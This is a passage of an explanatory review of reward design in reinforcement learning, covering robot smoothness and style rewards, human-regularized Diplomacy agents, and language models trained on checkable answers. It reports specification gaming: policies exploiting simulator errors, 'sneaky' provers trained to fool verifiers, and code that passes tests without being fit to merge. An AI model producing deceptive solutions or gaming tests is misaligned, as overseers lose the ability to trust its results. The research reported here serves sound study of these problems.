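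Part of the problem is that the CAPS temporal term penalises steady changes as much as zigzags. It treats the action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 alike because both change by 1 at every step. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise changes in the action's rate of change. Their term gives zero for the first sequence and 2 at each turn of the second. When the task was to follow a cosine wave, the average reward was −16.6 with no smoothness term, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with the new term. CAPS produced the smallest changes in action but followed the wave worst.

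In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the original temporal term and drop the spatial one. They prove that the temporal term provides some spatial smoothness by itself. If two states can lead to the same next state, the term pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. On average, the squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the squared difference between consecutive actions. This helps with sensor noise only if similar states tend to lead to the same next states, which is plausible for most robots but not certain.

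They also raise the weight steadily from zero during training, as Kordos and colleagues do with energy. On the Ant task with SAC, applying the full weight from the start reduced the reward from 3,656 to 2,572, and applying half the weight throughout reduced it to 3,129. Raising the weight gradually to its full value increased the reward to 4,251, with actions about as smooth as with half the weight. A rising weight lets the robot learn to walk first, instead of having to learn to walk and to walk smoothly at the same time.

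Other methods avoid a fixed weight on smoothness or apply the smoothing elsewhere. *DAMPER* (2026) adjusts the smoothness update at each training step based on how well it agrees with the reward update. *ZAPS-DA* trains a separate policy to imitate a smoothed record of the original policy's actions and leaves the original unchanged. *POISE* (2026) smooths the network that estimates future reward.

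Many engineers still penalize changes in action through the reward itself. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that this can increase oscillation when rewards are rare.

In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, Yu and Lee (2025) apply the temporal and spatial terms to drones, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and add a third term, with a weight of 0.6, for the size of the commands. Their reward already penalises high linear and angular velocity, but those penalties don't cover motor commands that oscillate too fast for the drone's body to follow. They also vary the simulated drone's mass and other properties by up to 10%, much as Jakobi added noise to his simulations, and test the resulting policies in real flights.

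Success in simulation is a poor guide to performance on a real robot. Ahn and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach a target without a smoothness term in the objective, and it came within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of simulated attempts but 2.8% of real ones.

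## Likeness to animals and people

A designer can calculate energy use from torque and joint speed, and smoothness from the difference between two commands. Nobody has a comparable formula for moving like an animal or for playing a game the way human partners expect, so researchers have used recordings of movement or records of past games to include these properties in the score.

### Naturalness without a formula

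In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) set out to give simulated characters lifelike movement. Earlier animators had rewarded symmetry, stability and low effort, which make many movements look better. But a limp is not symmetrical and a sprint takes a lot of effort, so a rule that suits one movement can spoil another. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each rule, and may have to do so again for every task.

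Copying a recording avoids having to define naturalness. The usual method penalises the distance between the character's pose and the recorded pose at the same moment. This works well for a single clip, but a character that has to reach a ball or dodge an obstacle must sometimes move in ways nobody recorded. With many clips, the designer also needs a separate planner to decide which one to follow. Peng and colleagues wanted the character to pick up the general manner of the recordings, which they call a style, and otherwise move freely.

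### Learning a style reward

Their method, adversarial motion priors, trains two networks at once. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, which learns to tell recorded motion from the policy's motion. It receives the state of the body at two consecutive moments and outputs a number, D. Training pushes D towards 1 for recorded motion and towards −1 for the policy's motion by minimising this quantity:

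loss = mean of (D − 1)² over the recordings + mean of (D + 1)² over the policy's motion

Peng and colleagues add a penalty that discourages D from changing steeply near recorded motion. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training. A formula then turns D into a style reward between 0 and 1, and the policy learns from a weighted sum:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × style reward

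The task reward covers what the character should do, such as reaching a target, and the style reward covers how it does it.

Suppose a movement makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the policy's motion. Ignoring the extra penalty, the loss is smallest when D = (p − q) / (p + q). If the movement is three times as common in the policy's motion as in the recordings, D is −0.5 and the style reward is about 0.44. If it is three times as common in the recordings, D is 0.5 and the style reward is about 0.94. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for movements that it makes too rarely. Once every movement is equally common in both, D is 0 everywhere and the style reward is 0.75.

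This reward is harder to exploit than a fixed formula because the discriminator keeps learning. If the policy finds an odd movement that the discriminator classifies as recorded, the policy will produce it more often, and the discriminator can then learn to recognise it.

The discriminator can still detect only differences that appear in its inputs. Peng and colleagues gave it the positions and velocities of the body and its joints. When they removed the velocities, a character that should have rolled across the floor tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. The discriminator needed the velocities in practice, even though two identical poses in a row show in principle that nothing is moving.

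Comparing only two moments at a time also helps, because it does not constrain the order of longer actions. A character trained on clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed both.

### Three rewards for one robot

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied the method to the Unitree A1, the four-legged robot that Fu and colleagues used in their energy experiments. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, which they converted to the robot's proportions. The robot's task was to move and turn at commanded speeds.

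They compared three rewards. One was the task reward alone. Another added 13 hand-written style terms from earlier work by Rudin and colleagues, such as penalties for high torque, collisions and sudden changes in action. The weights on these terms range from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for exceeding a joint's limits, which gives some idea of the tuning involved. The remaining reward combined the task reward, with a weight of 0.35, and the learned style reward, with a weight of 0.65. In simulation, the policies reached these speeds:

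| Commanded speed (m/s) | Task reward only | Hand-written style | Learned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 |

Their costs of transport were:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Task reward only | Hand-written style | Learned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
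| 1.2 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The task-only policy matched the commanded speed best of the three, coming within 0.02 m/s of every command. But at 0.4 m/s its cost of transport was 13 times that of the learned style, and moving one metre took as much energy as lifting the robot 14 metres. The policy moved by vibrating the robot's legs with large torques, which exploited errors in the simulated physics. Escontrela and colleagues considered the motion too violent to try on a real robot.

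The task-only policy's power, calculated as cost of transport times speed, rose by only about 40% while its speed nearly quadrupled. Most of the energy apparently went into the vibration rather than into moving forward.

The learned style fell short of every commanded speed, by 0.03 to 0.09 m/s. The reward penalizes such errors only slightly, because its speed term is proportional to exp(−error), with the error in metres per second. If that term has a weight of 1 within the task reward, correcting an error of 0.04 m/s adds about 0.014 to the total reward, and a drop of about 0.02 in the style reward cancels that gain.

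### The dog's habits

Neither the task reward nor the discriminator's inputs included torque or energy, so the low energy use came with the style. Escontrela and colleagues think the policy probably picked up efficient ways of moving that dogs had evolved over millions of years, but their experiment does not test this. Training on almost any recording of ordinary movement would rule out vibrating legs, even if the animal moved inefficiently. Training on recordings of a deliberately wasteful gait would help to separate the two explanations.

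Moving like a dog also does not minimise a robot's energy use. Fu and colleagues penalised power directly and got a walk with a cost of transport of roughly 0.26 on the same model of robot at a similar speed. The comparison with Escontrela and colleagues is rough, because only Fu and colleagues subtracted braking power from the total.

The robot also copied the dog's gaits. At 0.8 m/s it paced, moving both legs on one side together, and at 1.7 m/s it trotted. When the command jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, it switched from a pace to a canter. Escontrela and colleagues call pacing the optimal gait at low speeds, but they did not compare it with walking. Fu and colleagues' robot, trained without recordings, walked or trotted at low speeds. Pacing may therefore be a habit of the dog that does not particularly suit the robot.

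The recordings can also come from the robot itself. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PALO*, first trained a four-legged robot on flat ground using an objective with hand-written terms. They then recorded its gait and used it as the style for training on stairs, slopes and other difficult terrain. This avoids copying the motion of a body with different joints and proportions, but any flaws in the flat-ground gait become part of the style.

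### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, trained the Noetix N2, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall, to cross difficult ground without cameras. In simulation, a robot moved up a level of difficulty if it covered more than half of the required distance and otherwise moved down. The average levels reached were:

| Version | Stairs | Slopes | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
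| Full method | 5.76 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| No style reward | 4.74 | 4.89 | 4.32 |
| No training to filter sensor noise | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Earlier method with a style reward | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.33 |

Without the style reward, the simulated robots tended to move their left and right sides differently. On very complex ground, the real robot lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles. Both versions kept a dozen hand-written terms about how to move, including penalties for energy use and jerky actions, so the experiment does not show what the task reward alone would produce. But none of those terms compares the left leg with the right, so the symmetry apparently came from the recordings.

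In this experiment, likeness improved performance but was not enough by itself. The earlier method in the table, from Huang and colleagues (2025), also learns from a style reward, yet it performed about as well as the new method did without that reward. Filtering sensor noise mattered more than style. Shen and colleagues averaged several runs of each version but do not report how much the runs varied, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Outside the laboratory, the robot used the full method to complete a 100-metre obstacle course at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025.

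### Conventions that people do not share

A game player trained only to win can also develop habits that people do not have. These habits do little harm in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an agent that learns by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play, can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, provided the game is balanced. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go.

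No such guarantee holds when players need each other's help. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Many rules about who goes first would work if every driver followed the same one, but the car needs to follow the one people use.

Suppose two allies can capture a province only if one attacks and the other supports, and they must choose their roles at the same time. The plan "north attacks" works if both choose it, and so does "south attacks", but the capture fails if they choose different plans. If 55% of players choose the northern plan, it succeeds 55% of the time and the southern plan 45%. Self-play then makes the northern plan more common until everyone uses it. If the random starting policies had slightly favored the southern plan, everyone would have ended up using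 that one. Both outcomes get the same score, yet a player trained in one group would always fail with a partner from the other.

The board game Diplomacy has many such choices. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and an order to support another unit has to match that unit's order exactly. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Equally skilled players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

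Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a Diplomacy agent, DORA, by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, scored only 11.0%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs did far worse, scoring 1.1%.

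DORA also had trouble with programs that had not learned from people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random seed, then put one DORA among six copies of the other. The lone DORA scored 7.5% in one arrangement and 3.2% when the roles were swapped. The two had probably settled on different conventions, as in the example of the northern and southern plans.

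An agent that starts self-play from a network trained to imitate people does better against human-like opponents, but it gradually loses the network's human habits. In later tests, such an agent became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Once the other copies of the agent had stopped using a human convention, keeping it did not improve the agent's score.

### A penalty for departing from human play

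Jacob and colleagues added the missing property as a penalty. They first trained a network to imitate human players, which gives each possible move a probability. The agent then maximises

utility = expected game score − λ × KL(agent's policy, human model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent plays move a, τ(a) is the probability that the human model plays it, and the sum runs over all moves. KL is zero if the two policies are identical. The weight λ sets how much expected score the agent will give up to stay close to human play.

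If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy plays each move a with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(score of a / λ). Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual move's expected score is 0.02 higher. The agent plays the unusual move about 12% of the time when λ is 0.1, about 45% when λ is 0.01, and almost always when λ is 0.001.

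In no-press Diplomacy, this method predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then built it into self-play to train an agent, Diplodocus. People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so each simulated player drew its λ at random. During training, players in the Diplodocus-Low version drew either 0.0001 or 0.1, and those in the Diplodocus-High version drew either 0.01 or 0.1.

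In actual games, both versions modelled the other players as using a mixture of λ values up to 0.1, but after the first turn they chose their own moves with λ at 0.0001. At that weight, a move that people play 10% of the time needs an advantage of only about 0.0002 to become the agent's more likely choice. Likeness to people therefore does little more than break ties among the agent's own moves, like Funes's small reward for lightness, but it has a much larger effect on the moves the agent predicts for others.

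### A tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 50 games each, with one agent and six people per game. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. They received hourly pay regardless of results, to discourage collusion. The table ranks participants who played at least five games by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents and the starting country.

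| Participant | Games | Average score | Elo | Rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the results do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is so large that it is probably not due to chance.

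Much of the improvement probably came from training against opponents that imitated people. BRBot trained this way with no penalty on its own moves, and it still scored ten percentage points more than DORA. An agent can evidently learn to cope with human conventions from realistic opponents even if its own objective leaves those conventions out, much as robots learned to lift their feet on uneven ground.

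Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version was better, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak. They agreed more about DORA, which they criticised for attacking too many neighbours at once. One expert noted that it also failed to allow for players who take revenge instead of making their best move.

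### The costs of likeness

Rewarding likeness to examples can limit performance if the examples do not cover the whole task. Peng and colleagues trained characters to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 m/s, with equal weights on task and style. Characters trained on a mixture of walking, jogging and running clips scored 0.90 on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only walking clips they scored 0.46, because they never learned to run, and with only running clips they scored 0.63, because they could not move slowly enough. Even with varied clips, a policy may imitate only a few and ignore others that would suit the task better.

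Imitating people can also produce an agent weaker than the people it learned from. Jacob and colleagues cite Maia, a set of chess programs that imitate players at different levels. The strongest version learned from players rated between 1900 and 1999 but plays below that level in all but the fastest games. Predicting an expert's next move does not reproduce the planning behind it. The weakest versions, by contrast, appear to play better than the people they imitate. Players make different mistakes, so a program that chooses the most popular move avoids many of them, though it still copies mistakes that most players share.

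If missing planning is the cause, adding a search through future moves should make an imitator both stronger and more human. Jacob and colleagues tested this with a search that a human model guides. A setting determines how strongly the search favours the model's moves. The table gives the percentage of human moves that the search predicted correctly:

| Pull towards the human model | Chess players rated 1900–1999 | Professional Go players |
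|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Most of the settings Jacob and colleagues tested improved both prediction and playing strength, and some won over 90% of games against the human model alone. A designer who starts from pure imitation can therefore gain strength at first without losing any likeness. Weakening the pull toward the human model further makes prediction worse. The researchers did not test these programs against people.

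A large penalty would still rule out strong moves that people rarely consider. If the human model gives a move a probability of one in a million, but the move would raise the expected score by 0.1, the agent plays it only about 2% of the time with λ at 0.01 and almost always with λ at 0.001. Diplodocus avoided most of this problem by using a very low λ for its own moves. One of the experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low made some moves that were unexpected from a person but stronger than a person's.

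Human faults can also harm an agent through the opponents it trains against. BRBot's opponents copied human moves without planning, so they blundered more often than real people do. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, an agent trained this way can rely too much on its simulated opponents' mistakes. One expert observed that BRBot succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe errors. Diplodocus trained against opponents that combined human habits with some planning. In games against a varied group of other programs, its two versions scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%.

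## Language models rewarded for correct results

A large language model also starts by imitating human writing, as it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human text. Many developers then train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depends on whether its answers are correct. This reward doesn't measure how readable or long an answer is, or whether a programmer could maintain the code in it. The model's writing can therefore become less human, much as a Diplomacy agent that starts from human play gradually loses human habits when it trains against itself.

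### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The method needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a final answer. The program then compares the answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests. The reasoning affects the reward only through the result. (Some developers leave it unscored on purpose.)

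In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek set no other rules for the reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of thought might limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

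For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely when the answer's advantage is positive and less likely when the advantage is negative. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6.

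Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer happens to contain a digression or a sentence in another language, training makes those features more likely too. Over many questions these effects should cancel out, unless answers with digressions are correct more often than answers without them.

### Language mixing

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on thousands of readable examples and then added a term to the reward:

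language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek added the fraction of words in the target language directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, raising that fraction from 80% to 100% adds 0.2 points, as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points.

To measure the new term's effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of about 7 billion parameters both with and without it. The term kept the language of the model's reasoning consistent, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. Results with the term were about the same on a maths benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

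Mixing languages may help a model get the right answer. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces language mixing through the development of several models and identifies reinforcement learning on checkable answers as its main trigger. On a set of 500 maths problems, models that could mix English and Chinese were significantly more accurate than when the experimenters restricted them to one language. This suggests that the models stopped reasoning in a single language during training because mixing raised their scores.

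However, the restriction applied to models that had already learned to mix languages. A model trained with a language reward throughout can adjust to it, and the small loss in DeepSeek's experiment suggests that such a model reasons nearly as well in one language.

DeepSeek attributes the mixing partly to the base model, which had learned from text in many languages, especially English and Chinese. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mixing is most likely when the question is in neither of those languages, and it increases with the question's difficulty. The languages in the written reasoning also match those of the model's internal representations. A model that processes a Hindi question largely in English may therefore write some of its reasoning in English unless the reward discourages it.

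### Solutions that people struggled to check

A language reward covers only part of readability, because a solution written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured readability more directly by asking people to check solutions. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

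Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably with solutions from the starting model, but became slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful. Some of the decline may be due to length, since a reader with 45 seconds may not finish a solution that works through the problem three times.

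Kirchner and colleagues then added checkability to the reward. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones. A verifier that keeps learning is harder to exploit, as with Peng and colleagues' discriminator.

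By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the helpful solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor settings for those runs.

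They suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning freely and then writing a separate explanation for people to check. DeepSeek-R1 partly works this way. Its helpfulness reward depends only on the final summary, so that training for helpfulness interferes less with the reasoning. A reader checking the reasoning itself still has to rely on the language reward and the readable examples.

### Why answers get longer

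DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Until step 8,200, DeepSeek cut off any answer at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. So at least some of the added length was probably useful, unlike most of the growth in evolved programs.

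A simple model shows why reasoning keeps getting longer when length doesn't affect the reward. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right without any reasoning, and each step of reasoning removes a tenth of the remaining chance of error. The first step adds 5 percentage points to accuracy. The 51st adds less than 0.03, but if only correctness is rewarded, even that small gain raises the expected reward, and so does every later step. Now suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.001. The best length is then 38 steps, with an accuracy of 99.1%. If each step subtracts 0.01, the best length is 16 steps and accuracy falls to 90.7%.

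In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. If the reward depends only on the outcome, no finite average length is optimal, whatever the training algorithm or base model. They recommend subtracting a penalty for each step.

The experimenters also measured how much reasoning was unnecessary. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, each attempted 210 maths problems three times. For every correct solution, the experimenters cut the reasoning off after the first step, the second step and so on, and made the model answer immediately. They counted every step after the earliest correct answer as redundant. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and the benchmark. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough in at least half of the correct solutions. On the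 hardest problems, 46% to 85% of the steps were still redundant.

These percentages probably overstate how much a model could leave out. A single lucky guess after the first step makes the rest of the solution count as redundant. The measurement also relies on hindsight, since a model that has reached the right answer may still need to check it. When a different model had to answer from the same shortened reasoning, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the second model was weaker at solving the problems, but the drop also suggests the original models could often fill in reasoning they had not yet written.

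All four models also came from training in which the reward ignored length, so comparing them cannot show that ignoring length caused the redundancy. The theorem cannot hold where extra reasoning makes answers worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy typically rises with length up to a point and then falls. Beyond that point, a reward for correctness already discourages length. The survey also finds that models write far too much on simple problems and sometimes too little on hard ones, so shortening every answer by the same proportion would be a poor remedy.

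### Growth caused by the training formula

Some of the growth in answer length comes from the training algorithm rather than the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO, in its usual form, is biased because it divides each answer's contribution to training by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −0.6. Training discourages each token of the short answer with a strength of 0.006 and each token of the long one with a strength of 0.0006. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty on its wrong answers by making them longer.

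For correct answers, the bias is towards brevity, because GRPO's division by length gives each token in a short answer a stronger push. The net effect is to lengthen wrong answers in particular, where the extra text is least useful. Dividing by length can change what training produces without any change in the score, as can the rule that converts scores into offspring in an evolutionary search.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions where nearly all or nearly none of the answers are correct. They call the result Dr. GRPO. To compare the two versions, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

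Answers grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. When progress slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. The reward function was the same for both, so the difference in length must come from the formula. Liu and colleagues did not retrain DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so their experiment does not show how much of the growth in that model's answers had the same cause.

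They also found the same bias in all five open-source implementations they checked of an older algorithm, PPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried over the division by length from the earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because every text has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also finds the bias in GRPO and reports that a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on wrong answers as well as correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer without getting more accurate.

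### What length penalties save and lose

Correcting the formula removes one cause of growth but leaves length with a weight of zero in the reward. To make length count, developers commonly use this reward, as given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026):

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

γ is the penalty per token. It applies only to correct answers, so shortening a wrong answer doesn't raise the reward. With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 points, one of 8,000 earns 0.2, and one of 12,000 earns −0.2. A wrong answer earns more than −0.2, so on a problem that takes 12,000 tokens to solve, the model gets a higher reward for answering incorrectly.

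A very small γ avoids that problem but can still have a strong effect under GRPO. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, and half have 1,000 tokens and half 1,100. With γ at 0.00001, their rewards are 0.99 and 0.989. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.0005, so the short answers get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1. Training then favors 100 fewer tokens as strongly as it would favor correctness on a question where half the answers are wrong. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be 0.0005 and −0.0005. Funes's tiny reward for light LEGO cranes would have gained influence in a similar way under tournament selection.

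Rewarding brevity may be useful on easy questions, where the model can improve only by being briefer. It could do harm if the model then becomes briefer on harder questions too. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with the reward for correctness often makes models worse, and gives a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question as one of two reasons.

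*StartLux-Decision* (2026) tests a penalty that applies only after a model exceeds a budget of tokens. A budget of 512 tokens cut the length of the reasoning roughly in half, but accuracy on a benchmark of paired decisions fell to 52.9%. (One version trained without any length penalty scored 61.7%.)

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a more selective method, which estimates how much each step contributes to the answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. The method produced a better balance of accuracy and length on maths benchmarks. The result depends on how finely the program divides the reasoning, since very short pieces give misleading estimates and very long ones hide unnecessary reasoning. Penalizing individual steps tries to separate useful growth from bloat, which covariant parsimony pressure in genetic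 programming could not do.

Answers can also get longer after training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that stronger quantization generally makes answers longer and less accurate. A penalty on overthinking shortened the reasoning for every model and level of quantization tested, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in most cases. Reasoning shortened most in the most heavily quantized models, which had the most unnecessary reasoning.

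### Code that passes its tests

Tests are a convenient reward for programming because a computer can run them in seconds. They check what a program does, but usually not whether its documentation is clear or whether another programmer could change it safely. Maintainers of a software project look at these properties before they merge a contribution into the project's code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared how often an AI agent's code passed tests with how often it was fit to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People had originally taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand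 and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

The percentages of reviewed submissions with each kind of problem were:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

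METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with the people who normally make the decision. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the code.

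Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human contributions that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests.

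The maintainers rejected some of these contributions for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Only the complaints about style and standards are clearly about properties the objective left out. When code passes the tests without solving the problem, the objective included correctness but measured it badly.

Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for such cases among failed contributions and found them in one of 27 problems. Correcting for them made little difference to its results.

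The newest model in METR's comparison is now about a year old. The software company Cognition has since published FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores whether maintainers would merge a contribution, so developers can now measure a property that test scores leave out. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. That figure is a poor guide to the average contribution today because it is second-hand, covers only the hardest problems and predates several stronger models.

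### Evaluation and training

METR compared two ways of grading finished code and found that test scores overstate how useful the code is. This does not show that training on tests made the code worse. Poor documentation could have other causes, since the agents may not have known each project's standards and had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

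The experiments on readability and length support a stronger conclusion because they compare models before and after training, or models trained differently. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model's solutions became harder to check as training for correctness continued. DeepSeek's smaller model mixed languages more without the language reward than with it. An equivalent experiment on code would train one model on tests alone and a copy on tests plus a grade for maintainability, then have maintainers review code from both without knowing which model wrote it.

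Until someone does this, METR's table provides a little evidence. Reinforcement learning favours whatever is more common among successful answers than among failed ones. Documentation and formatting were about as bad in the submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed, so rewarding passes might not change either much. This evidence is very weak because only four submissions passed, all for different tasks.

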